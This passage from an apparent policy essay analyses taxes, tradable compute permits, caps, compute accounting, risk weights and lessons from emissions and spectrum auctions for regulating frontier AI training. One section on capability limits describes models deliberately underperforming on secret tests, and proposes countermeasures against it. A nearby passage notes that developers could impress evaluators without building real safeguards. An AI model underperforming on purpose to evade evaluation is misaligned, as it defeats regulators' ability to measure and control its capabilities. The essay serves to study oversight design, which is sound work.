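A tipping point whose location is unknown is closer to the gentle case. Suppose the catastrophe would cost 640 and is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 16 units. Each extra unit in that range, from the first to the last, then adds a one-in-sixteen chance of causing it, or an expected harm of 40. So b is zero and a tax of 40 is the better policy. Someone who wants a cap because of a tipping point needs at least a rough idea of where it is.

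A better argument for a cap is that the same discovery can make training both more profitable and more dangerous. Weitzman noted that the case for a cap is stronger when the costs and benefits of restraint rise together, because a tax lets developers train more just when training does more harm. With σ² = 4, c = 1 and b = 0.5, the tax does better by 1. But if every shock of 2 to the cost of restraint comes with a shock of 1 to its benefit, the cap does better by 1. Costs and benefits seem likely to rise together for frontier AI, since customers pay for a model's ability to do difficult work, and the same ability makes it dangerous if misused.

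Nobody has measured either slope for frontier training. Bids in an auction would reveal something about c, but b depends on the harm from models that don't exist yet. Weitzman thought planners unsure of the slopes would often prefer to fix the quantity, since a tax can go disastrously wrong if b is very large or c is close to zero. His example was a rescue operation that needs a certain number of aircraft. Ordering airlines to supply them wastes money, but offering a price risks getting too few.

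He also found that the case for a price gets stronger as the number of independent producers increases, because a price shifts the work to whoever can do it most cheaply. That is a reason not to give A and B a fixed 4 units each. Tradable permits also shift the work this way, but they keep the total fixed.

Countries that regulate AI separately could choose differently. *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (Weitzman, 2019) extended the model to countries whose pollution harms one another. Each government should still compare its own two slopes, as long as the countries' uncertainties are independent. But American and Chinese developers learn from each other's algorithms, so a discovery would probably change the value of compute in both countries at once.

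### Price floors and ceilings

*Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty* (Roberts and Spence, 1976) provided the theory for combining tradable permits with a tax. For example, a government can issue 8 permits, sell extra ones at a ceiling price of 45, and buy permits back at a floor price of 35. The table shows what happens when compute is worth 10 less or 10 more per unit than expected.

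| Value of compute | Tax of 40 | Cap of 8 | Cap of 8 with floor and ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 lower | 6 units | 8 units, price 30 | 7 units, price 35 |
| As expected | 8 units | 8 units, price 40 | 8 units, price 40 |
| 10 higher | 10 units | 8 units, price 50 | 9 units, price 45 |

When compliance costs differ from what was expected, the hybrid lets both the price and the quantity of permits adjust. This appeals to governments because permit prices in emissions markets have both collapsed and spiked. Burtraw, Holt and colleagues (2020), in *Quantities with Prices*, found that a supply of permits that responds to the price is more efficient than a pure cap or a pure tax when compliance costs are uncertain.

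But a price ceiling removes the guaranteed limit on total training that makes a cap useful near a tipping point. The US Congressional Budget Office's *Managing Allowance Prices in a Cap-and-Trade Program* pointed out that a ceiling limits the price but lets emissions exceed the cap. If the new algorithm raised the value of compute by 20 instead of 10, developers would buy permits at 45 until they were using 11 units. A government could prevent this by limiting the extra permits to a reserve of one, so that the total could never pass 9. A price floor doesn't carry this risk, because it can only reduce the amount of training.

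Roberts and Spence's idea also works with more than two prices. A government could release the seventh permit only at 35 or above, the eighth at 40, the ninth at 45 and so on, so that each minimum price matches the harm from that unit. *Price-Responsive Allowance Supply in Emissions Markets* (Burtraw, Holt and colleagues, 2022) proposed a practical way of doing this for pollution. For AI, the government would need to estimate the harm from each additional unit, which Dales thought nobody could do for water.

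### Proposals to tax AI

Sammet and Wale designed a tax on training for a hackathon on slowing progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across most kinds of work. The tax depends on the number of parameters in the model multiplied by the amount of training data. A common estimate of a language model's training compute is six times that product, with the data counted in tokens (pieces of words), so this is close to a tax on FLOP. At their chosen rate, the tax on a model the size of GPT-3 would be $1 billion, which by their figures is about 200 times the cost of training it. The tax on a small model that detects skin cancer would be almost nothing.

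Their reason for a constant rate is similar to the problem of the unknown tipping point. A rate that climbed very steeply with model size could leave small models alone and make dangerous ones unaffordable, but a discovery that made smaller models equally capable could undermine it. Suppose the government sets the tax at $1 trillion for the size it considers dangerous, and developers then learn to build an equally capable model at half that size. The tax on that model would still be $500 billion under a constant rate, but might be only $1 million under a very steep one. A constant rate also prevents a developer from saving money by splitting its data into batches and training on them one after another.

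Bornstein and Bedi list several other charges, including a tax on the tokens that companies sell to users, which would apply to inference but not training. They also cite a proposal to tax data centres' electricity at 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour. This would add about $16 million to the cost of a 90-day run on 100,000 chips, at 1.4 kilowatts per chip including cooling. Renting the chips at $2 an hour each would cost $432 million, so few developers would change their plans because of the tax.

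Another option is a deposit that a developer pays before training and gets back with interest if the model causes no safety problems within a set period. This charges developers for harm instead of compute, so a careful developer would pay nothing in the end. But the government would have to notice the harm and trace it to the model, and no deposit would be large enough to cover a catastrophe.

Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, would charge developers for cooperating. A matchmaker with no power to force anybody would help them pool chips and data, and would spend the fees on alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Since pooling speeds up AI development and leaves less time for safety work, the fee would be

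λe^(−λT) × D × 2(k − 1)/μ

In this model, D is the damage from a misaligned AI, T is the years left for safety research, and λ is how fast that research progresses. The first part, λe^(−λT), is the safety lost by having one year less for research. The last part is the number of years lost. In it, k is the factor by which pooling multiplies the value of the companies' projects, and μ is the yearly growth of that value. With invented figures of λ = 0.1, T = 5, k = 1.05, μ = 0.5 and D = $1 trillion, each deal shortens the research time by 0.2 years and the fee is about $12 billion.

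Developers would pay the fee only if cooperation was worth more to them, and Kapelko assumes that for large companies it usually would be. A developer that trains alone pays nothing, so the fee can't replace a limit on training. Kapelko also proves that the scheme fails if too much of the research money ends up making AI more capable, and that arranging more deals doesn't prevent this.

### Does only the total matter?

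A reader of Sammet and Wale's proposal objected that AI is unlike carbon. A thousand motorists do a thousand times as much harm as one, so it makes sense to charge each for their share of the harm. But the first company to train a model more powerful than any before it creates a new danger, while a company that trains a similar model a year later adds much less. The reader suggested a levy only on models near the size of the current best, or a rule that such models need international permission.

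The objection applies equally to tradable permits. Trading between A and B left the total at 8 but raised A's holding from 4 to 6. If A uses all 6 in one run, that run is 50% larger than an equal limit would have allowed.

Suppose each developer carries out one run, and the harm from a run is h times the square of its size. Total harm is h(4² + 4²) = 32h under equal limits and h(6² + 2²) = 40h after trading. If h is 5, trading adds 40 of harm, which cancels the gain from trade. If h is higher than 5, society is better off without trading. An equal split gives the lowest total harm whenever harm grows faster than the size of a run.

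Trading could also reduce the danger, although the price doesn't make this more likely. A might be much more careful than B, or B's 2 units might be too few to train anything dangerous, leaving only one frontier developer for inspectors to watch.

*Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities*, published by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, examines the assumption more formally by extending Weitzman's model to several regulated goods, which here would be A's restraint and B's restraint. If the goods are not perfect substitutes, fixed limits can be better than tradable ones. If the harm from A's training doesn't depend on how much B trains, trading is never the best of the three policies. In the simplest case, with two similar developers and unrelated shocks, trading has exactly half of a tax's advantage or disadvantage relative to fixed limits, so whenever trading is better than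 fixed limits, a tax is better still.

### What happened to sulphur dioxide

Permit trading has shifted harm from some places to others before. The US Acid Rain Program, which Congress created in 1990, capped sulphur dioxide from power plants and let the plants trade permits nationwide. The gas forms fine particles, which kill more people where more people live. Chan, Chupp and colleagues (2017), in *The impact of trading on the costs and benefits*, estimated the effects for 2002 by modelling what plants would have done under other rules.

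The first comparison was between trading and a uniform emissions standard for 761 coal-fired generating units, with their total emissions held the same. Trading saved about $200 million, or roughly 20% of compliance costs, and health damage was slightly lower. However, these units had emitted about 40% more than their own permits for the year allowed, mostly by buying permits from others, and the comparison left those purchases in place.

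Chan and colleagues therefore ran a second comparison, between trading and a scenario in which each plant in the programme emitted only what its own permits allowed, including any saved permits it used that year. Total emissions were 10.2 million tons in both cases. Trading raised health damage by $2.1 billion, or 1.8%, and caused an estimated 386 additional deaths. The increase in damage ranged from $750 million to $3.4 billion, depending on the assumed value of a life and the assumed link between pollution and death. The $200 million saving can't be subtracted from the $2.1 billion, because the two figures cover different groups of plants and compare trading with different alternatives.

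Permits had moved from the thinly populated West to the Midwest and East. Low-sulphur coal comes mostly from western mines, so western plants could cut emissions cheaply and sell their permits. Eastern plants paid more to cut emissions and had more people living downwind. The highest bidders were therefore often the plants whose emissions did the most harm.

The highest bidder for training permits could likewise be the most dangerous developer. Economists usually address this by making buyers surrender more permits where their emissions do more harm, and Christoph's risk weights follow the same principle. This approach requires a measure of harm for each buyer, which Chan and colleagues could calculate from wind patterns and population, but AI has no equivalent measure yet.

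### Adding a ceiling on each run

A per-run ceiling directly limits the size of the largest run. Suppose again that A and B each do one run and trade permits under the cap of 8, but that neither run may exceed the ceiling.

| Ceiling | A's run | B's run | Gain from trade | Permit price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 2 | 40 | 40 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 30 | 30 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 20 |

A ceiling of 5 removes half of the increase in A's run but only a quarter of the gain from trading, because developers make the most valuable trades first. The first unit that moves from B to A creates 30 of value and the second creates 10. If harm is 5 times the square of each run's size, the value left after subtracting harm is 320 under equal limits, 320 with unrestricted trading and 340 with the ceiling. The ceiling also reduces the government's revenue from auctioning 8 permits from 320 to 240.

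The loss could be smaller than the table's figure, because A could still buy a sixth unit and use it for a separate model or an experiment. If that was worth almost as much as a larger run, nearly all of the gain would remain. The government would need to count any later training of a model towards that model's ceiling. Otherwise, A could train up to the ceiling and then continue under a new name.

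The loss could also be far larger. The example assumes that each additional unit is worth a little less than the one before, but some training projects may be worthless below a certain size. If A's model needs 6 units to work, a ceiling of 5 stops it. B then uses 5 units, and the total value falls from 520 to 175. An equal limit of 4 would also stop A's model, as would a tax high enough to make 6 units unprofitable. A's engineers may know whether 5 units would be enough, but A would have a strong incentive to tell the government that 5 is too few.

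## What would a permit count, and would the limit hold as methods improve?

A tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same warming whoever emits it, so an emissions regulator can simply count tonnes. But two developers can each spend 10^26 FLOP and end up with very different models, because one has better data or algorithms, and next year's developers will get more out of the same compute than either of them. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, still considered compute the best first filter for finding models that need scrutiny, since it roughly tracks capability and developers can estimate it before training begins. But they called it an imperfect proxy for risk and advised against using it alone to decide what a developer must do. A permit market would rely on compute more heavily than a filter does, because every FLOP would have a price.

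### What goes into a model

Training has two main stages: pretraining on plain text, then reinforcement learning, which rewards success at tasks. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the compute used in pretraining, because later training usually took about 1% as much and developers repeated it too often to keep measuring it.

That advice is out of date. According to *Predictable GRPO* (2026), reinforcement learning for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1-Zero took 3.75% as much compute as pretraining, and OpenAI used more than ten times as much reinforcement learning compute for its reasoning model o3 as for the previous one, o1. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that GPT-5 needed less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI used a smaller model and concentrated on the later stages of training. A permit that counted only pretraining would miss the part of training that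 developers have been expanding fastest.

Developers also use existing models to make new ones. In distillation, a small "student" model learns from a larger "teacher". DistilBERT, an early student, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. Under a cap, training the teacher would also require permits, so distillation is a loophole mainly for teachers trained before the cap began or in a country without one. Developers can also merge two similar models by averaging their weights, which produces a third model with almost no compute.

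The European Union has had to settle some of these questions for its 10^25 threshold. Its count includes pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. The count for a distilled model also includes the compute of the original, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* adds that a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. That rule is a sensible way to decide who files reports, but under a permit system it would let four companies each add 30% to the same model, together using more compute than the original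 run, without buying a permit.

### Two ways to count the same model

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, proposed seven rules. A developer would count everything it spends on a project, including abandoned runs, teacher models and data generation. It would leave out open models and data it got free from others, and any work that only reduces risks to society. It could estimate figures it can't obtain, but would have to file an itemised report that auditors can check. Governments would set separate thresholds for compute and cost, because a developer can pay people to write data instead of generating it by machine, and would update both regularly.

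Casper and colleagues give DeepSeek-V3 as an example of a misleading count. Its developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million, which excluded the cost of the stronger model from which V3 had learned. Casper and colleagues also proposed an exemption for open models. A developer could abuse it by releasing a half-finished model, downloading it again and claiming the exemption, so they suggested counting anything the same developer had released within about six months.

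In the appendixes to *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, counts every computation whose result could have changed the finished model. If another model wrote some of the training data, he also counts that model's training, and the training of any model that wrote its data, stopping only where a person significantly changed the material. He includes free models but excludes trial models that people looked at and rejected.

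The table shows both methods applied to a hypothetical model, in units of 10^25 FLOP. The model's developer generated training data using its own teacher model and a free model from another company.

| Stage | Final training only | Casper and colleagues | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other company's training of the free model (40) | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Training the teacher (30) | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Generating data (4) | 0 | 4 | 4 |
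| Failed runs and experiments (15) | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Pretraining (20) | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Reinforcement learning (10) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Training to refuse criminal requests (1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 31 | 79 | 105 |

At the earlier invented price of $1 million per 10^24 FLOP, the permits would cost $310 million, $790 million or $1.05 billion, depending on the counting method. Aguirre's example of a per-run ceiling is 10^27 FLOP, which would cost $1 billion at that price. His count would put the model just over the ceiling, while Casper and colleagues' count would put it well below. For a developer with many failed runs and no outside model, Casper and colleagues' count would be higher than Aguirre's.

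Aguirre's exemption for rejected trials also depends on a person doing the rejecting. If an AI system picks the best of several runs, the rejected runs could have changed the result, so his definition counts them. This matters more as AI does a larger share of the research.

Both methods measure the compute behind one model, which suits a threshold or a ceiling. A cap, however, has to count each FLOP only once. If the teacher in the table trained ten students, counting its 30 units toward each of them would use up permits for 300 units. It would be simpler to require permits for compute when the chips run, regardless of what the run produces. The developer in the table would then owe permits for 80 units, which covers everything except the free model. That model's own developer would already have surrendered permits for it if the training took place under the cap. A government that also wanted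 a per-run ceiling would need to keep both counts.

### Effective compute

Better methods let a developer reach the same capability with less compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the usual way of expressing this:

effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute

If a new training method needs only a third of the compute, developers can achieve with 10^26 FLOP what previously took 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Suppose efficiency triples every year and a government holds its cap at 10^27 FLOP. After three years, the cap would allow 27 times as much effective compute as it did at the start. To hold effective compute steady, the government would have to cut the cap by two-thirds every year, to 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP after one year, 1.1 × 10^26 after two, and 3.7 × 10^25 after three.

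Nobody knows how quickly better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a reduction by a factor of roughly 2 to 6 a year. Epoch AI's best guess, which includes the later stages of training, is a factor of 10, with an 80% chance that the answer lies between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* compares the models that reached each level of capability with the least training compute, and suggests the factor might be 60.

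| Efficiency gain per year | Source | Effective compute after three years under a constant cap | Yearly cut needed to hold it steady |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | *International AI Safety Report 2026*, low end | 8× | 50% |
| 6× | *International AI Safety Report 2026*, high end | 216× | 83% |
| 10× | Epoch AI, best guess | 1,000× | 90% |
| 60× | MIRI | 216,000× | 98% |

The data behind these estimates are poor, because developers rarely disclose their training compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared individual pairs of models and found improvements of anywhere from 2 to 400 times a year. The paper calls this method quite unreliable. In an extreme example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. At that rate, a year's improvement would be 5^12, or about 244 million times.

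The estimates also measure different things. MIRI's figure is for catching up with an existing capability, and distillation helps with that much more than with building a model better than the teacher. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how fast the frontier would advance under a cap, though it is more useful for estimating how soon people with few chips could match an older frontier model. On the figures used earlier, a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP takes about 160,000 H100s for 90 days. After three years of tenfold annual gains, 160 H100s could produce an equally capable model in the same time.

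In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), who also works at MIRI, worried that as training methods improved, a regulator would have to keep lowering its limit and inspecting smaller clusters. If a single consumer chip could eventually train a dangerous model, limits on compute would stop working. He concluded that governments wanting to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably also have to restrict some research. CNAS's *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024) had reached a milder conclusion, that limits on compute slow the spread of a capability but don't stop it.

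*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) provides important evidence on the other side. The researchers removed well-known improvements from small language models one at a time and measured how much more compute the models then needed. Most saved little, and together they reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 10. The researchers traced 88% of the gains they could reconstruct (on a logarithmic scale) to two changes whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. One was a better balance between model size and data. The other was the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which needed about an eighth of the compute of its predecessor, the LSTM, to reach an easy target and about a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one.

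If that pattern holds, much of the measured efficiency progress came from growth in compute, and a cap that slowed compute growth would also slow efficiency progress. The table would then overstate how quickly a constant cap loses its effect. But Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments of at most about 10^18 FLOP and extrapolated to 10^23, and they didn't test better data or reinforcement learning. Epoch AI also points out that models improved over the year before its February 2026 article without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily.

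A government could build the decline into the permits, for example by announcing each year how many permits a unit of compute requires. It would often get the number wrong. If it cut the cap by two-thirds a year and efficiency rose tenfold each year, effective compute would still grow 37-fold in three years. If efficiency only doubled each year, the same schedule would cut effective compute to 30% of its starting level, and developers who had bought chips would be angry. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, recommended regular reviews of the EU's threshold. Reviews of a cap would be harder, because each one would change the value of permits companies already held. Heim and Koessler add that a limit might sometimes need to go up if experience showed that models of a given size were safe.

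A schedule based on past rates could also fail suddenly if AI systems took over the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) modelled whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more chips or researchers, and it did in 49% of simulations. Tadepalli warned against reading this figure as a probability, and the model leaves out the possibility that a shortage of training compute, which a cap would create, holds progress back. The rate of efficiency gains accounted for 45% of the uncertainty, more than all the other inputs combined.

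### Would a cap speed up the search for better methods?

Permits raise the cost of compute, so developers gain more from methods that use less of it. At $2 an hour to rent an H100, a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP costs about $700 million, and a method that cuts the compute needed by 10% saves the developer about $70 million. Permits at $1 million per 10^24 FLOP would add $500 million to the cost of the run, and the same method would then save about $120 million.

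Permits would add little to the cost of finding such a method. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The experiments behind the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, so their permits would have cost $40. About half of the innovations would have been possible even if researchers had been limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, or to eight H100s. Barnett concluded that caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and acknowledged that scarcity might even push researchers towards methods that need less compute.

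China's experience fits that concession. After the United States restricted exports of advanced chips, DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on a weaker chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, and Chinese developers put more effort into efficient models, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026). But nobody can observe how efficient DeepSeek would have become with unlimited chips.

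A reader of *Cruxes for overhang* argued that developers who can always buy more chips neglect efficiency, so a limit could lead them to make many easy improvements they had passed over. The author doubted that developers neglect efficiency, since they already gain from any method that makes their next model better for the same money, with or without a cap. This seems right for large savings, and a permit price would matter mainly for smaller ones that aren't worth an engineer's time today.

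Barnett's own figures also suggest that research is becoming harder to do on a few chips. The median compute used to develop an innovation, excluding innovations that needed almost none, grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued to 2028, the median would be around 10^24 FLOP, and a cap near that level might slow research. He counted only published, successful experiments, so the true requirements were probably higher, though researchers short of compute might have found ways to use less.

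### Thinking longer instead of training more

A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers and generally does better with more time, so developers can increase capability through inference instead of training. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capabilities index had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The speedup began roughly when reasoning models and heavier reinforcement learning arrived. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws based on the size of pretraining could become less effective as developers turn to such methods. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, noted that existing compute thresholds in the EU and elsewhere don't mention inference.

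Ansari illustrated the problem with hypothetical figures for a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers at once, but only 10^24 if it can reason at length or try many times. Suppose each answer then takes an extra 10^16 FLOP. A service with 2.5 billion prompts a day would use up the saving in training compute within four days, so its operator would do better to train the larger model. A laboratory that wanted answers to 10 million hard research questions would use only 10^23 extra FLOP, about a thousandth of what it saved. Using more compute per answer to save on training is therefore most attractive for a developer using its model internally to speed up AI research, which is the use that worries people who want a cap.

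Aguirre would also limit inference to 10^20 FLOP per second, or about 250,000 H100s at 40% utilisation. Barnett thought very large amounts of inference might need big clusters that inspectors would already be watching.

Training is also hard to distinguish from inference. In reinforcement learning, the model generates thousands of attempts at a task, using the same computation as it would to answer a customer. A permit system would have to count those attempts as training. The AI Futures Project foresaw that a developer could pay an outside company to produce and grade the attempts, or train on records of its own customers' conversations. It proposed that frontier companies agree not to do either. A permit system could instead charge developers for the estimated compute used to produce the data they buy, as Casper and colleagues' rules would allow.

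### Risk weights

If equal amounts of compute aren't equally dangerous, a regulator could charge riskier developers more, as Christoph proposes. But developers must hold permits before they train, and evaluators can't test a model that doesn't exist yet. One solution is for the regulator to set a provisional risk weight before training and correct it once evaluators can test the model.

The run in the earlier example needs 500 permits at $1 million each if its weight is 1. Suppose the regulator sets a provisional weight of 1.2 because the developer's last model helped users break into computer networks. The developer buys 600 permits for $600 million and spends $40 million on better safeguards. After training, evaluators fail to get past the safeguards, and the regulator lowers the weight to 0.9. The developer now owes only 450 permits and sells the other 150 for $150 million, a gain of $110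 million after the cost of the safeguards. If the evaluators had gotten past the safeguards and the regulator had raised the weight to 1.5, the developer would have had to buy another 150 permits.

Each 0.1 change in the weight is worth $50 million here, which gives developers a strong incentive to build good safeguards and an equally strong incentive to impress the evaluators without building them. Lenient weights would also loosen the cap. If permits cover 10^27 FLOP at a weight of 1 and the average weight falls to 0.8, developers can use 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP. A government could prevent this by never setting a weight below 1, so that careful developers avoid a surcharge instead of earning a discount.

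Banks have had the same incentive for years, because they must hold more capital (shareholders' money) against riskier loans. Rules introduced in the 2000s let large banks estimate that risk with their own models. *The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) studies the change in Germany using records of individual loans. Banks there adopted the new approach at different times, so the study could compare loans made under it with loans made under the old one.

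Banks systematically underreported risk, and those that stood to gain more from doing so underreported more. An earlier version of *The limits of model-based regulation* found that banks' estimates of default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points too low. Loans made under the model-based approach defaulted more often than other loans, yet had significantly lower risk weights. Large banks gained at the expense of smaller ones.

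Christoph's evaluators would be independent, so developers would have less control over their weights than German banks had over theirs. But the AI Futures Project expects AI companies to press outside assessors to call their models safe, and thinks it is hard to build an institution that can resist. AI regulators would also lack the evidence that exposed the banks. Loans default every year, so researchers could compare the banks' predictions with actual defaults, whereas an evaluator who underestimated the chance of an AI catastrophe might look accurate for a decade.

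### Measuring capability directly

The regulator could instead measure what models can do. Epoch AI's index combines results from many tests into one score. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. The regulator would not need to adjust a limit on the score every time someone found a better algorithm, and the limit would cover gains from reasoning if the evaluators gave the model enough time to reason.

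The scores are too imprecise to base large payments on. Epoch AI's range for Gemini 3 Pro ran from about 151.5 to 158.4, which is wider than the gap between most leading models. The ranking also depends on the subject, with Astra ahead in mathematics and Fable ahead in software engineering. In November Epoch AI changed its statistical method to better estimate the uncertainty. Under a legal limit, such a change could suddenly put an unchanged model over the threshold.

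Developers already train models to do well on popular benchmarks, and those models can score higher than their usefulness in real work would justify. Under a capability limit, a developer would instead want its model to look weak. Secret tests help prevent inflated scores, since nobody can train for a question they haven't seen, but a model can do badly on a secret test as easily as on a public one. The AI Futures Project suggests giving the model extra training on the tested tasks, which should bring out hidden abilities, and having AI auditors check the developer's research for signs that it trained the model to underperform.

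Capability can't replace compute as the unit of a permit, because a developer can't know before training exactly how its model will score. But the government could use capability to help decide how many permits to issue. If the best models improved faster than it intended, it would issue fewer permits the next year, without having to work out how much of the improvement came from algorithms, data or longer reasoning. The correction would come only after the models that prompted it existed, so the government would need to start with a cap low enough to leave room for models more capable than expected.

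## What have spectrum auctions achieved, and where have they failed?

New Zealand began auctioning radio licences in 1989, and many other countries have followed. These auctions provide more than thirty years of evidence on what happens when large companies must bid for a right that a government rations.

Radio licences are scarce because signals interfere. If two transmitters use the same frequency in the same area, receivers may pick up neither clearly, so governments usually give one user the sole right to a band of frequencies there. A mobile operator with a wider band, measured in megahertz (MHz), can carry the same calls with less equipment, which is why operators pay for spectrum.

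### From hearings to auctions

The United States gave spectrum licences away for 67 years after the Radio Act of 1927, according to Hazlett's *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users* (1995). The regulator, now the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), held comparative hearings, in which rival applicants argued that they would serve the public best. The hearings were slow and favoured applicants with good lawyers. According to RCR Wireless' *Cellular licenses*, an official designed a shorter hearing in 1981 for the first mobile-phone licences. The agency still received more applications than it could handle, so it turned to lotteries. Entry was cheap, so people with no intention of building a network won licences and sold them to companies that wanted to build one.

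If trading worked perfectly, this would have affected only who got the money. But a paper on the FCC's website argued that bargaining after a hearing can take years, and that a licence winner can hold out for a high price when another company needs its licence.

Leo Herzel proposed selling spectrum licences in 1951, and Coase developed the case in *The Federal Communications Commission* (1959). He argued that society could prevent interference the same way it keeps two farmers from planting the same field, by defining property rights and letting people buy them. He asked why officials, rather than "the ordinary pricing mechanism", should decide whether the police, a taxi service or a film studio gets a frequency (reprinted in the Fraser Institute's *Applied Transaction Cost Economics*, 2023). Communications experts mocked the idea and the industry opposed it. Congress authorised auctions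 in 1993, and the FCC held its first in July 1994.

### How the auction works

A licence for one city is often worth more to a company that also holds one for a neighbouring city, so the FCC needed a format for selling many related licences at once. Economists including Paul Milgrom and Robert Wilson designed the simultaneous multiple-round auction to do this.

Before the sale, each company pays a deposit that determines the quantity of licences it can bid on, measured in bidding units. In each round, companies bid on any licences they like. The FCC then publishes the highest bid on each licence and sets a minimum bid for the next round, perhaps 10% higher.

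An activity rule stops companies from waiting to see what the others do. A company counts as active on a licence if it holds the highest bid or makes a new one. If the rule requires activity on 80% of a company's eligibility, a company with 100 units of eligibility that is active on only 40 drops to 40/0.8 = 50 units for the rest of the auction.

Bidding stays open on every licence until a round passes with no bids on any of them. For example, companies A, B and C each want only one of two licences, East or West. A values the East licence at 90 and the West at 40, B values them at 80 and 60, and C values either at 50. Bids rise in steps of 10. The table starts when A has the highest bid on the East, at 50, and C has the highest bid on the West, at 40.

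| New bid | Highest bid, East | Highest bid, West |
|---|---|---|
| (Position so far) | A, 50 | C, 40 |
| B bids 60 for the East | B, 60 | C, 40 |
| A bids 70 for the East | A, 70 | C, 40 |
| B bids 50 for the West | A, 70 | B, 50 |
| Nobody bids | Sold to A | Sold to B |

B switches to the West when the East becomes too expensive. If the FCC had sold the West first, B might have let C have it in the hope of winning the East, and ended up with nothing.

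The Congressional Budget Office reported that the FCC collected $8.0 billion from spectrum auctions between 1994 and 1996 and expected another $19.0 billion by 2002, far more than almost anyone had forecast. It also found that auctions were faster and cheaper than hearings or lotteries.

### Messages in the bids

Open bidding rounds help companies learn what licences are worth, but they also let rivals communicate. Klemperer (2002) described a 1999 German auction of ten spectrum blocks in which each new bid had to be at least 10% above the last. Mannesmann opened with 18.18 million marks per MHz on blocks 1–5 and 20 million on blocks 6–10. Its only serious rival, T-Mobile, saw that raising 18.18 by 10% gives almost exactly 20, and took this as an offer to share the blocks equally at 20 million. The auction closed after two rounds, with each company holding half the blocks.

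Bidders in an American spectrum auction in 1996–97 used the last digits of their bids to warn rivals off, a finding that Fox and Bajari credit to Cramton and Schwartz. US West and McLeod were competing for licence number 378, in Rochester, Minnesota, when US West bid $313,378 and $62,378 for two licences in Iowa that McLeod had seemed certain to win. McLeod understood the warning and gave up Rochester. The FCC later made bidders choose from a menu of amounts, so they could no longer signal with the last digits.

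Companies can also keep prices low without sending each other messages. In 2000 Austria sold twelve blocks of spectrum to six companies, each of which could win two or three. Suppose each block is worth 100 to each company. At a price of 10, a company with two blocks gains 2 × (100 − 10) = 180. To win a third, it has to raise the price until a rival gives up, say at 60, and then pay 60 for each of the three, which leaves it 3 × (100 − 60) = 120. So every company does better by stopping at two, and in Austria the bidding ended soon after it started.

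### Winners who didn't pay

In 1996 the FCC sold 493 licences, known as the C block, to small businesses and let them pay over ten years. NextWave, a new company, won 63 of them for $4.74 billion, according to the Department of Justice's *NextWave Personal Communications Inc. v. FCC*. It paid $474 million down, as the appeals court noted in *NextWave Prsnal Comm v. FCC*. C-block winners agreed to pay more than twice what large operators had paid for similar licences a year earlier.

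Payment in instalments encourages such bids, because a company that can walk away risks only its deposit. Suppose a licence will turn out to be worth either 50 or 150, with equal probability. A company that has to pay in full will bid at most 100. A company that pays 10% down and can abandon the rest will bid P as long as

½(150 − P) − ½(0.1P) ≥ 0

It can therefore bid up to about 136 for a licence worth 100 on average. The highest bidder may then be the company with the least to lose in a bankruptcy.

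NextWave filed for bankruptcy in June 1998. According to a U.S. House of Representatives hearing, 20 other licensees eventually did the same. eWeek's *NextWave, FCC Settle Wireless Spectrum Battle* describes what followed. The FCC declared the licences cancelled and took bids of $16 billion for them in January 2001. Five months later an appeals court ruled that the FCC had no right to cancel them. In November 2001 the Department of Justice announced a settlement that would have brought the Treasury $10 billion, but Congress did not approve it in time. The Supreme Court agreed with the appeals court in 2003. The parties settled in 2004, and early in 2005 the FCC resold the licences it had got back.

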